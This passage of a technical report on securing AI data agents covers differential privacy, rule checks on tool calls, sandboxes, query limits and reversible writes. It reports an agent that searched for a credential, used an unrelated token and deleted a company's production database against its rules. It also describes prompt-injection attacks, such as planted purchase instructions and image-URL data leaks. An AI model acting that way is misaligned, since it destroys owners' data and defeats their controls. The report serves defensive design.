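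Checking the query history takes time. According to Summers and Wu, DataLawyer, a 2015 system whose rules can refer to earlier queries, more than doubled the running time of every query when it recorded provenance. Repeated questions are also hard to recognise, because two differently worded queries can mean the same thing. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) notes that detecting such equivalence is undecidable in a rich enough query language, much like query containment.

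Some rules are easier to apply to a history of queries. If a rule requires every contributing value to be above 10 and a query uses an 8, no later query can undo the violation, so the system can stop there. Summers, Mohammed and Wu suggest starting with rules of this type but leave enforcement over several queries as an open problem.

Liu and colleagues use automatically generated conversations to train the language model itself to recognise questions that would reveal a secret when combined. This doesn't require exact rules about which combinations are dangerous, but the protection depends on the model.

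### Adding noise

The other main remedy is to make each answer slightly wrong at random. Differential privacy defines how much randomness is enough. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of a database that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A randomised method *A* meets the standard if, for every set of possible answers *O*:

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including Ella's data can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11%, so anyone who sees an answer can learn little about Ella from it.

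The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. Suppose the company caps each person's travel expenses at $500 and sets ε to 1. A common method then adds noise with an average size of $500, the cap divided by ε. Someone who subtracts the two noisy totals gets an estimate of Ella's $400 that is off by $750 on average. That error is larger than the cap, so the estimate is nearly useless.

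The department's manager also gets a poor answer, since an average error of $500 is 38% of the true total. For 2,000 employees with total expenses of $520,000, the same error is only about 0.1%. Noise therefore suits statistics about large groups and ruins many questions about small ones. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* shows the effect on advertising campaigns:

| Campaign | True number of views | Number reported with noise | Error |
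|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 35 | 38 | 9% |
| 201 | 142 | 182 | 28% |
| 202 | 21 | 26 | 24% |
| 302 | 99 | 98 | 1% |

As an alternative, Google offers "difference checks", which compare results with earlier ones. In the same example, these leave all the numbers exact.

If someone can ask the same question repeatedly, the noise averages out. The average of 100 independent answers has about a tenth of the error of one answer. A system therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε that its answers can use. By the simplest calculation, a budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each, and then the system has to stop answering. A data agent could use the whole budget on exploratory queries that the user never sees.

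*DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) combines noise, a minimum group size and a privacy budget in one program that sits between the analyst and the database. The program first checks that the query uses a permitted part of SQL and that enough of the budget remains. It then limits how many rows each person can contribute and drops any group whose true number of people is below the minimum. It also drops groups whose noisy count is too low, because the presence or absence of a very small group could itself reveal something. Finally, it adds noise to the remaining results.

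DPSQL+ uses a tighter calculation of the privacy budget already used, so in tests it answered more queries for the same budget than SmartNoise SQL, an existing program. However, it accepts only queries that return aggregates, and it forbids some ordinary ways of nesting queries. In the strictest test, with ε at 0.1, it dropped groups from a query that joined and grouped tables, and Matsumoto and colleagues left that query out of the accuracy results. The program also loses its record of the budget used when it restarts, so a builder has to store the total elsewhere.

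The SQL a language model chooses can affect how much noise an answer needs. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of a hospital researcher who asks how many patients received a certain drug from cardiologists. The model could link cardiologists to prescriptions directly or go through patient visits. Both queries give the same answer before noise is added. But one cardiologist may have hundreds of prescriptions, so changing a single row could change the first query's count by hundreds, while each visit has only a few medication orders. The first query may therefore need far more noise.

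PIMENTO searches for a correct query that needs as little noise as possible, and found the best one in 75.3% of its benchmark cases. The search itself must also protect privacy, because its choice of query depends on the data. PIMENTO also uses a model to translate written privacy policies into database views, which a person can inspect before use. No model judges individual requests when they arrive. Sadia and colleagues report no leaks when the translation is correct, but the best models reached an F1 of only 89% at translation, so the inspection is essential.

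### Applying the rules to an agent's tool calls

Agents also send emails, buy products and edit files, often using data they have just read. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, September 2026) extends Data Flow Control to these actions by treating each tool as a pair of tables, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. When the model calls a tool, the software treats the call as a new row for the input table and runs the tool only if the row passes the rules.

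In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again. During checkout, the agent reads an email advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills too. The call to buy the pills looks normal, but it fails because a rule requires the product's identifier to match a shirt in the user's order history. The software then returns the failed condition and the tables to use to the model. The model must write its next attempt as a query on those tables, which makes the source of each value explicit.

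This feedback has a large effect. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with planted instructions, Summers and colleagues tested three responses to a violation using the open model Qwen3 235B. All three cut successful attacks to about 0%. Compared with no defence, their effects on completed tasks were very different:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success, in percentage points |
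|---|---|
| Stop the agent | −36.2 |
| Report that it broke a security policy | −10.5 |
| Explain the failed condition | +6.5 |

With full explanations, the agent completed 61% of the tasks. The nine other defences tested, including CaMeL, which tracks where values come from, either let the agent complete far fewer tasks or stopped far fewer attacks. Across four benchmarks and five models, the average attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, depending on the benchmark.

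The enforcement is deterministic, but several steps around it depend on a model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the rules, using a small set of examples that people had corrected. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that some rules may be too strict and others too loose. One model, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer tasks on another benchmark because the rules blocked safe actions.

A model also extracts the facts that the rules rely on, such as the permitted recipient of a payment, from the user's request. If the user names no recipient, the rule compares every payment with a placeholder that matches no real account, so it blocks them all. If the model extracts the wrong recipient, the rule permits payments to that recipient instead.

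Other rules need a judgement about text. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, a rule can confirm that the account number appears in the bill, but not that the number is genuine. A model therefore checks the bill for planted instructions, and another checks a file for secret keys before the agent publishes it. Many AgentDyn attacks put the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so the 0% attack rate depends partly on these judgements. The test also used only one style of attack, and an attacker who knew about the checking model might do better.

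Because the rules check one tool call at a time, an agent could still make two permitted calls, one for the department's travel total and one for the total without Ella. Ang and colleagues want to track information through queries, Python code, files and prompts so that one rule could cover the whole sequence. Databases can already trace a total to its source rows, but no comparable method exists for a paragraph a model has written from those rows.

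## Confining side effects, network reach and resource use

A query that reads only permitted data can still write a file, contact another machine or occupy the server for days. Table permissions and rules about combining data don't fully prevent these effects. Builders therefore also limit what the database, the agent's code and the chat window can reach, and how much work one request can cause.

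### How a SELECT can act

Besides developer-written functions, a SELECT can call built-in functions that read files on the server or change the session's settings, and extensions add others. A table's data may also be stored elsewhere. When a query reads a foreign table in PostgreSQL, for example, the server fetches the rows from another database or a file.

PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes three roles that let an account read files, write files or run programs on the server. These roles bypass the database's permission checks on files, so column permissions and row policies do not protect against an account that holds them. The manual warns that such an account could gain superuser powers. An ordinary role like `analyst` has none of these abilities unless an administrator grants them.

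DuckDB has no separate server and runs inside the application's process, so a query can use whatever files and network connections the application can. DuckDB's security documentation advises developers to treat SQL "like code in Bash or Python". A query can also cause DuckDB to load an extension automatically or use a stored cloud credential. If that credential allows writing to a storage folder, the query can write there too.

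| Feature | What a query could do with it | How an administrator can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Server files in PostgreSQL | Read or write files on the database server | Don't grant `pg_read_server_files` or `pg_write_server_files` |
| Server programs in PostgreSQL | Start a program on the database server | Don't grant `pg_execute_server_program` |
| Foreign tables in PostgreSQL | Use data on another server | Don't grant access to them, or block them all with `restrict_nonsystem_relation_kind` |
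| Files and web addresses in DuckDB | Read local or remote files, or write local ones | Turn off `enable_external_access` and list the permitted folders |
| Extensions in DuckDB | Load code that adds functions or network access | Turn off automatic loading and installation, and community extensions |
| Stored credentials in DuckDB | Read or write cloud storage | Store only credentials with narrow permissions |

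A setting protects the system only if the generated query can't change it back. DuckDB locks some security settings by itself. Once an administrator has turned off community extensions, for instance, nobody can turn them on again without restarting the database. Limits on memory and processor threads don't lock themselves, so the application should lock everything as its last step:

```sql
SET allowed_directories = ['/srv/reports'];
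SET enable_external_access = false;
SET memory_limit = '4GB';
SET threads = 4;
SET lock_configuration = true;
```

PostgreSQL has no equivalent lock for settings that ordinary users may change, including the one that blocks foreign tables, so withholding the permission is more reliable there.

Willison (2026), in *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution*, evaluated DuckDB's settings from Python and found that they effectively restrict queries to approved data, but DuckDB's documentation says that the settings can't replace a sandbox. DuckDB shares a process with the application, so a flaw in DuckDB or an extension could expose everything the application holds. Locked settings are a reasonable defence against a model's mistakes, but queries that planted text might influence also need a sandbox.

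A structured interface doesn't automatically remove the problem. DuckDB's Python functions accept file paths and filter expressions, and a filter can contain a complete query. Code that turns a model's choices into a filter should build the filter from approved columns and values, and never pass on text the model wrote.

### Where data can leave

A database server mostly answers connections from other machines and rarely needs to open its own, except for jobs such as backups and replication. A firewall can therefore block all its other outbound traffic with little disruption. A function that tries to contact an outside address will then fail, whatever permissions the query has.

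Customers of a cloud data warehouse don't control the provider's firewall, so they depend on the provider's settings to limit network access. According to Snowflake's *External network access overview*, custom functions and procedures can reach external locations through an "external access integration", which specifies the stored credentials they may use. Snowflake's *Creating and using an external access integration* adds that Snowflake denies access to any location that an allowed network rule doesn't list. The role that runs generated queries should have permission to use such a function only if the task requires it.

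Snowflake's notebooks, where people and agents run analysis code, also start with outbound access blocked. Snowflake Labs' *Network & EAI* lists three steps for opening it: create a network rule, link the rule to an integration and attach the integration to the notebook session. If any step is missing, installing a software package hangs or fails with a connection error, as if the package site were down. An agent might keep retrying, and an error message stating that the policy blocked the connection would save that effort.

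Once rows reach the machine that runs the agent, the database's network rules no longer protect them. Claude Code's sandbox addresses this by relaying all its internet traffic through a program called a proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy runs outside the sandbox, allows only approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The sandbox also restricts file access, because code could otherwise alter files in a way that lets it escape the sandbox and regain network access. The network limits are still needed to prevent code from sending out any file it can read.

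Finally, data can leave through the chat window that displays the answer. When the window loads an image from the web, it sends the image's address to the site that hosts it, and that address can contain data. Suppose an instruction planted in a customer record makes the model add an image whose address includes customers' telephone numbers. Displaying the answer would send the numbers to the site's owner, even if the user clicked nothing. If the sales analyst's own browser makes the request, the request bypasses the database's firewall and the agent's proxy.

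OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this risk for images, link previews and pages that an agent opens. A database assistant can avoid most of it by refusing to load outside images and previews. It loses little, since the application can draw its own charts.

### Blocking all traffic or allowing some addresses

Blocking all outbound traffic is the easiest rule to check, but it disables useful features. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people with sensitive data, comes close to this rule. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists other restrictions: deep research and agent mode are unavailable, answers may not show images, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis,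 although it can still work on files the user uploads.

Data could still leave through connected apps, which Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off in company workspaces. OpenAI tells administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. Writing to a place an attacker can view is risky even through a trusted app. Reading is less likely to send data out, but it can supply data that another action leaks. Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop an instruction planted in an uploaded file from making the answer wrong.

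A list of allowed addresses keeps more features working. The agent's code could install packages or look up exchange rates, for example. But any listed site that accepts uploads could receive company data, and OpenAI points out that a trusted site may redirect a request to an untrusted one. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people can learn to click through.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing a private telephone number would normally fail this test. When an address fails, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the warning shows the information that would be sent.

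| Rule for outbound traffic | What still works | How data might still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything except the model's provider | Queries and analysis with installed tools | Through the provider |
| Allow listed sites | Package installation and approved services | Through a listed site that accepts uploads or redirects requests |
| Load only addresses already public | Reading most public web pages | Through other channels, such as connected apps |

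The first row has an exception because many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers. According to Claude Code's documentation, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another chosen provider whether or not a sandbox is used. An organisation that can't accept this has to run the model itself.

A proxy can also distinguish reading from writing on the same site. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser. It applies its rules to the messages that the browser sends to websites, because it is hard to tell from clicks and keystrokes what an action does. A similar rule could let a database agent read a public page on a site but not post to it. The control point needs access to the contents of each message, so a proxy outside the browser would need to decrypt the traffic.

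Most database agents can start with all outbound traffic blocked, since their data and analysis tools are already inside the organisation. *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), a summary of advice from the Cloud Security Alliance, also recommends this default. Administrators can then allow an address when a task needs one.

### Sandboxes for analysis code

The Python code that data agents run on query results needs its own limits, because it can open files and network connections without going through the database. The main choices differ in how much they separate the code from the rest of the machine:

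| Where the code runs | What separates it from the rest of the machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Nothing | Almost no delay |
| In a separate process with operating-system limits | Rules on files, network access and system calls | Little delay, but the rules differ between operating systems |
| In a container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | Some start-up time and a software image to maintain |
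| In a small virtual machine | Its own operating system on simulated hardware | More memory and usually a longer start-up |

Running code in the agent's process is fast, but the code can read anything in the agent's memory, including database passwords, so this option suits only code that the developer wrote and tested. WebAssembly is an exception, because a WebAssembly program can use only the memory and functions that its host provides. DuckDB offers a WebAssembly version and recommends it as one way to sandbox queries.

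The next two options share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and the network. A program uses system calls to request access to these. A system-call filter blocks the kinds of call the program doesn't need, which leaves fewer kernel features for an attacker to exploit. Builders often add such a filter to a container, but a serious flaw in the shared kernel could still let code escape.

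A virtual machine has its own kernel, so escaping from it usually requires a further flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. The extra barrier justifies its overhead when a service runs many customers' code on the same machines, since one escape could expose all their data. A restricted process or a container may be enough for code that draws a single analyst's charts.

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands takes the second approach. It uses existing features of Linux and macOS, covers any programs that the commands start, and avoids the work of managing a container. Anthropic found that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, and Anthropic gives none for speed or for the number of attacks stopped.

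The same post overstates the protection when it says that the sandbox keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". According to Claude Code's documentation, a sandbox reduces the damage from a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk, because the agent can use any remaining network access to leak any data it can read. Code in the sandbox can also change any project folder it has permission to write to.

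The boundary may not cover every tool either. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools and any Model Context Protocol servers run outside the sandbox for shell commands. If an agent sends its SQL through such a server, the sandbox limits its Python code but not its queries. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine covers these tools too, but if the server that sends the queries is also inside, its database password would be there as well.

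Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code avoids this problem for Git, which developers use to store and share code, by keeping the real credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy also checks each request, for example to ensure that new code goes only to the permitted branch. A database could sit behind the same kind of proxy.

A web proxy alone could leave a database on the same computer open to the agent's code, because programs on one machine can communicate through local sockets, which bypass the proxy. PostgreSQL accepts connections this way, sometimes without a password. Anthropic offers an optional system-call filter that blocks these sockets on Linux.

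### Limits on time, memory and data

The default limits in many databases are too loose for generated queries. PostgreSQL's time limits are all off by default, according to *Client Connection Defaults*. Databricks' *STATEMENT_TIMEOUT* gives a default limit of two days per statement. Rempe suggests 30 seconds as an example limit for model-written code, although a long report may need more.

The PostgreSQL manual advises against setting these limits for the whole server, because they would also affect maintenance jobs and other users. An administrator can set them for the login that the agent uses, here called `sales_agent`:

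```sql
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET statement_timeout = '30s';
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET transaction_timeout = '2min';
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s';
```

The first limit applies to each statement separately, so ten statements sent together could run for five minutes. The second covers a whole transaction. The third ends a session that sits idle with a transaction open, as an agent's session might while the model writes the next query. An open transaction can hold locks that block other users, and it keeps PostgreSQL from clearing out old versions of rows.

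These are starting values, and generated SQL can change them for its own session. The application should therefore keep its own timer.

#### A join with no condition

Suppose a company has 10 million sales and 10 million customers. The analyst asks for total sales to existing customers, and the model forgets the condition that matches each sale to its customer. The database then has to pair every sale with every customer:

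10,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 100,000,000,000,000

That is 100 trillion pairs. At 100 million pairs a second, the query would take about eleven and a half days. Its total would also be 10 million times too large, because it would count each sale once for every customer. With the right condition, each sale matches one customer, and the 10 million pairs take a tenth of a second at the same speed.

Several common limits would miss this query. Suppose the database has to read 80 MB from each table:

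| Limit | Does it stop the query? |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds for each statement | Yes, after about 3 billion pairs, or 0.003% of the work |
| 1,000 rows in the result | No, because the result is a single total |
| 4 GB of memory | Probably not, because the database can add up pairs without storing them |
| 1 GB of data read | No, because the query reads only 160 MB |
| Two queries at a time | No, but it prevents many copies from running together |
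| Two minutes of database time per session | Yes, if the system counts the time while the query runs |

The memory limit would matter if the query had to sort the pairs, because the database would need to store them. It might then move them to disk, so DuckDB separately limits the size of its temporary files.

Row caps keep a large result from filling the model's prompt and limit how much data a single answer can expose, but they often don't reduce the work of running the query. In BigQuery, adding a LIMIT to a query on an ordinary table doesn't reduce the amount of data read or the price, according to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*. Clustered tables, which BigQuery keeps in sorted blocks, can be an exception. The application should also include a notice in the model's prompt when it has cut off a result, or the answer may present the first 1,000 customers as all of them.

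BigQuery can cap the data a query reads. It estimates the amount before the query starts, and if the estimate exceeds the "maximum bytes billed" setting, the query fails at no charge. The estimate can be too high for clustered tables, so the cap sometimes rejects a query that would have stayed within it.

A separate BigQuery limit is better at catching the missing join condition. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* says that customers who pay by the amount of data read can use about 256 seconds of processor time for each mebibyte (MiB, slightly more than a megabyte) read. The example reads 160 MB, or about 153 MiB, which allows roughly 39,000 seconds. If one processor handles 100 million pairs a second, the join would need a million seconds, so it would fail.

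Processor time and waiting time can differ greatly. With 2,000 processors working at once, the join could use its 39,000 seconds of processor time in about 20 seconds. Even a 30-second timeout would therefore stop it later than the processor limit would.

#### Budgets for a whole session

An agent can stay within every limit on individual queries and still use too much. If it tries 20 versions of a query and each fails after 30 seconds, the database has worked for ten minutes. A session budget limits the total time or data used across all attempts. The application has to keep this total outside the model's control, and should reserve part of the budget before each query starts. Otherwise, several queries that each fit within the remaining budget could start together and exceed it.

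Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* describes daily limits on how much data BigQuery queries can process. By default, a project can process 200 tebibytes a day, and its users have no individual limits. In Google's example, an administrator limits a ten-person project to 50 TB a day and each user to 10 TB. If five users reached their limits, the project would reach its own, and BigQuery would stop working there for all ten users.

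A service account counts as one user, so if everyone using an application shares one account, a single runaway session can use up the whole allowance and block the rest. The application needs a smaller allowance for each person or session, and the agent's queries may need a separate project so that they can't use up the allowance for scheduled reports.

### Cancelling work that is already running

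A database may keep running a query after the application stops waiting for it. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't check during a query whether the application is still connected. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, says that the server then completes "work that nobody will ever see". When turned on, the setting `client_connection_check_interval` makes PostgreSQL check regularly and abort the query if the connection has closed. AWS's *Dead connection handling in PostgreSQL* also lists its default as 0, which means off.

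Snowflake likewise finishes queries that are already running by default if the connection drops, for example because of a network failure. An administrator can have it abort them after five minutes instead. If the user closes the connection, Snowflake immediately aborts any query that the program was waiting for.

Retries multiply the load from abandoned queries. Suppose the application stops waiting for the faulty join after 30 seconds, but the database has no timeout. If the agent resends the query each time, ten copies will be running after five minutes, each with more than eleven days of work left. If the application enforces the limit of two queries at a time by counting only those it is waiting for, the abandoned copies won't count toward the limit.

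The application should therefore record an identifier for each query, send the database a cancellation request if the query exceeds its time limit, and confirm that the query has stopped before allowing another attempt. In PostgreSQL, a separate supervising account with the `pg_signal_backend` role can cancel other accounts' queries, except those of superusers. The agent's account shouldn't have this role. A database timeout is still useful in case the application crashes before sending the cancellation request.

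Stopping a Python analysis program doesn't necessarily stop a query it has sent or other programs it has started. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine ends the programs inside, but the application still has to cancel their database queries separately. The database can undo a cancelled query's unfinished changes to its own tables, but it can't recall a message that a function has already sent to another system.

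## Gating writes and making them reversible

An agent that corrects records or processes refunds needs write access, so its builder needs a way to catch bad writes early and repair those that get through. A database can undo a write before it's committed, but reversing it after that requires a record of the old data. A well-designed system classifies each write by its effect, tries it in a transaction or on a copy, shows the rows it would change, obtains approval, commits the change and keeps a record for reversing it.

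### Classifying a write by its effect

A command's name can be misleading. In July 2026, a command for comparing database designs emptied a production database. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for actions such as sending data to outsiders. R1 actions can be undone exactly, while R2 actions can only be compensated for, which leaves a limited difference that the user accepts.

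Exact restoration has three conditions:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent's own account can restore that state without anyone's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

An audit log may meet only the first. If an action has several effects, the hardest one to reverse determines its class. An unrecognised action counts as R4. The scheme ignores incidental notifications, so changing a sale's region could count as R1 even if a trigger emailed the customer about it. A builder who cares about such emails has to count them as separate effects.

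Classifying tools also involves judgement. Sufi reviewed a sample of the 536 tools in the project's registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the registry's and 67 were higher.

### An update meant for 12 rows

Suppose the `sales` table has grown, and employee 7 now has 12,000 sales, all recorded in the north. A sales administrator explains that the 12 sales from 3 March took place at a trade fair in the south, and asks the agent to correct their region. The model leaves out the date:

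```sql
UPDATE sales
SET region = 'south'
WHERE emp_id = 7;
```

The controls described so far would probably allow this. The administrator's role has permission to change regions, and the update finishes well within 30 seconds. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a check in the database toolkit Prisma 8 that can reject any UPDATE without a WHERE clause, but this update has one.

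To test the update, the application opens a transaction and runs it. PostgreSQL reports 12,000 changed rows. The application summarises them and rolls the transaction back, which leaves the regions as they were. This is how the summary compares with the one for a corrected query:

| | Model's first query | Query with the date added |
|---|---|---|
| Rows changed | 12,000 | 12 |
| Dates of the sales | January 2021 to November 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
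| Change to `region` | north to south | north to south |
| Total value of the sales | $2,400,000 | $2,400 |

The row count reveals the mistake, so a fixed rule can compare it with the 12 in the request and, if they differ, return the query to the model without human review. If the request gives no number, the rule could set a limit, such as 100 rows, and send anything larger to a person.

Ten sample rows might not have been enough, because each would show one of employee 7's sales moving from north to south, which is roughly what the administrator asked for. An approver needs the total number of rows, the range of dates, the name of the database, any triggers or linked tables, and whether the system can reverse the change. The application should get these facts from the database, because a summary written by the model may describe the intended change rather than what the query would actually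 do.

Rolling back a trial doesn't recall any message that a trigger has sent to another system. For tables with such triggers, the trial should use a copy of the database with no network access.

### Tying approval to the exact change

The administrator might take an hour to respond. Keeping the trial transaction open that long would block other changes to the same rows, so the application has to run the update again after approval. In the meantime, the model might produce a different query, or someone might add a thirteenth sale for 3 March.

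Approval should therefore cover one exact action. The application stores the statement, the database, the role, the 12 sale numbers and their old regions. Once the administrator approves, the application runs the stored statement in a new transaction and checks that the same 12 rows change from the same old values. It commits if everything matches; otherwise it rolls back and asks for approval again. The approval should also expire and work only once.

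If the administrator had approved "updates to the sales table", the 12,000-row version would have passed too. Madden calls the override flags in older database tools "blank cheques" because they allow any data loss that follows. The flag in Prisma 8 allows only the operations listed in the current plan, such as deleting a particular column. But an agent can add that flag itself, so it doesn't prove that a person agreed.

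### Rules, models and people as gates

| Who decides | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time, almost instantly | Can't tell whether the 12 rows are the right 12 |
| A model | Can compare the change with a request written in prose | Can misjudge it, and planted text can influence the decision |
| A person | May know things the system doesn't, such as who attended the trade fair | Takes time and may approve without reading |

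These gates can be combined. In Phan, Mai and colleagues' *AskDB* (2025), a model decides when a database assistant must ask the user for confirmation. The model treats a request as high-risk if it would change data, involves a large or sensitive table, or is vague, such as "clean up old logs". The assistant then presents a plan with warnings and waits for a "yes". Deleting or emptying a table requires a second confirmation.

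If the model wrongly classifies a request as low-risk, the request skips confirmation, so a fixed rule requiring confirmation for every write would be safer. The tests of AskDB also don't measure whether confirmation catches mistakes, because the simulated user approved everything.

Asking more often increases the burden on people. Waghmare and Sufi estimated this burden by applying different gates to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on two benchmarks of agents using tools. They also checked 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action:

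| When the gate asks | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have paused |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Before actions that are hard to reverse, including possible leaks after the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last gate would require approval about 1.6 times per run, so a person who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would receive more than 30 requests. Its advantage over requiring approval for every write came entirely from treating web visits as possible leaks. Saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it, so that the gate could allow the addition without approval, removed only one request from the harmless runs.

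These figures count interruptions but don't measure how carefully people would respond. Evidence on approval fatigue is mostly anecdotal. In a commentary on the PocketOS deletion described below, The Daily WTF points out that users of the coding tool Cursor can put an outside tool on an allowlist so that its actions no longer need individual approval. Even with this limited evidence, it makes sense to control routine writes with fixed limits and reserve human review for those that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

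### Ways to reverse a write

| Method | What it can restore | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Everything a transaction changed in the database | Works only before the commit |
| Database branch | Nothing needs restoring, because the trial leaves production untouched | Production may change before someone applies the result |
| Saved old values | The particular rows that changed | The system has to save them before the write |
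| Point-in-time recovery | The whole database at a chosen moment | Removes later valid changes as well |
| Compensating action | Something close to the earlier position, as with a refund | Leaves traces and may cost money |

A branch is a separate version of a database that shares unchanged data with the original, so the system doesn't have to copy everything. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on tasks that create many short-lived branches, and none completed the benchmark. One of them, Neon, finished 3% of the steps in a 1,000-step search because it limits simultaneous branches. A gate for writes needs far fewer branches, perhaps one for each proposed change, so this result matters less here. But a branch covers only the database, so if the agent tries a new table design on a branch, its Python session may still hold details of the old design.

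Point-in-time recovery restores a full backup and replays the database's log of changes up to a chosen moment. Suppose the 12,000-row update ran at 10:00 and someone noticed at 14:00. Restoring the production database to 9:59 would correct the regions but erase everyone's work since then. A better option would be to restore a separate copy to 9:59 and use it to repair the 11,988 wrong rows, skipping any that someone has edited since the update.

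Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem in their recovery tests. Restoring a saved version of a file erased later edits, and deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row added afterwards. When they merged the versions instead, edits to separate paragraphs survived, and the software set overlapping edits aside.

Backups can also fail when someone needs them. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how GitLab, a code-hosting company, lost its production database in 2017 because of an engineer's mistake. Several of its backup systems turned out to be unusable, and GitLab restored the database from a copy made six hours earlier for its test environment.

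None of these methods can recall a sent message or disclosed data. If the agent has emailed the wrong regional totals to a supplier, repairing the table doesn't change what the supplier has read, and sending a correction is only a compensating action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) presents a design for agents that operate ordinary applications. Its undo screen lists the steps it would reverse and marks the effects it can't. Without those marks, a user might think that undoing the task had reversed everything.

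### GoEX and later systems

*GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for building undo into agents, is an open-source program for running actions chosen by a language model. A person checks the result of each action and reverses it if necessary, instead of approving the action beforehand. GoEX tries to limit the damage from actions that might be irreversible. According to *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (2024), GoEX handles databases, files and web services, runs actions in containers and keeps credentials in a separate vault.

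Checking actions afterwards could reduce the number of approvals, but it requires someone to notice the mistake in time and a way to undo every action. The way to undo an action often has to be set up beforehand, because a command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to rebuild it.

*CoAgent* (2026) divides every tool into three parts. The first saves whatever is needed to undo the action, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and rows. Payments and emails to outsiders cannot be reversed, so the system holds them back until all the agents with priority over the sender have committed their work.

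*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox until the whole task commits. If a later step fails, the system can discard them. This protects only against mistakes found before the commit.

Other designs use the saga, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step of a long process with a compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent. POLAR itself looks for a sequence of reversing steps before an action runs, and rejects the action if it seems too hard to reverse. The version tested checks the current state but doesn't simulate the full state after the action.

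Rollback features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27. Even fewer could undo effects outside the agent, such as payments or deletions.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, written the next day. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, and searched for a credential that would let it do so.

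The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's rules both prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest level available. The two accounts differ on several other points:

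| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full power | Yes, tokens could cover a single workspace, project or environment | Narrower tokens existed, but neither account describes one limited to domain changes |
| Where were the backups? | In the deleted volume | Railway also kept disaster backups at another site | Both kinds existed |
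| Was the data lost? | Yes, three months of it | No, Railway recovered it | Railway recovered it after Crane wrote |

Railway's documentation page *Backups* supports Crane's account of the volume's own backups, warning that wiping a volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's post of 27 April confirming that the data was back.

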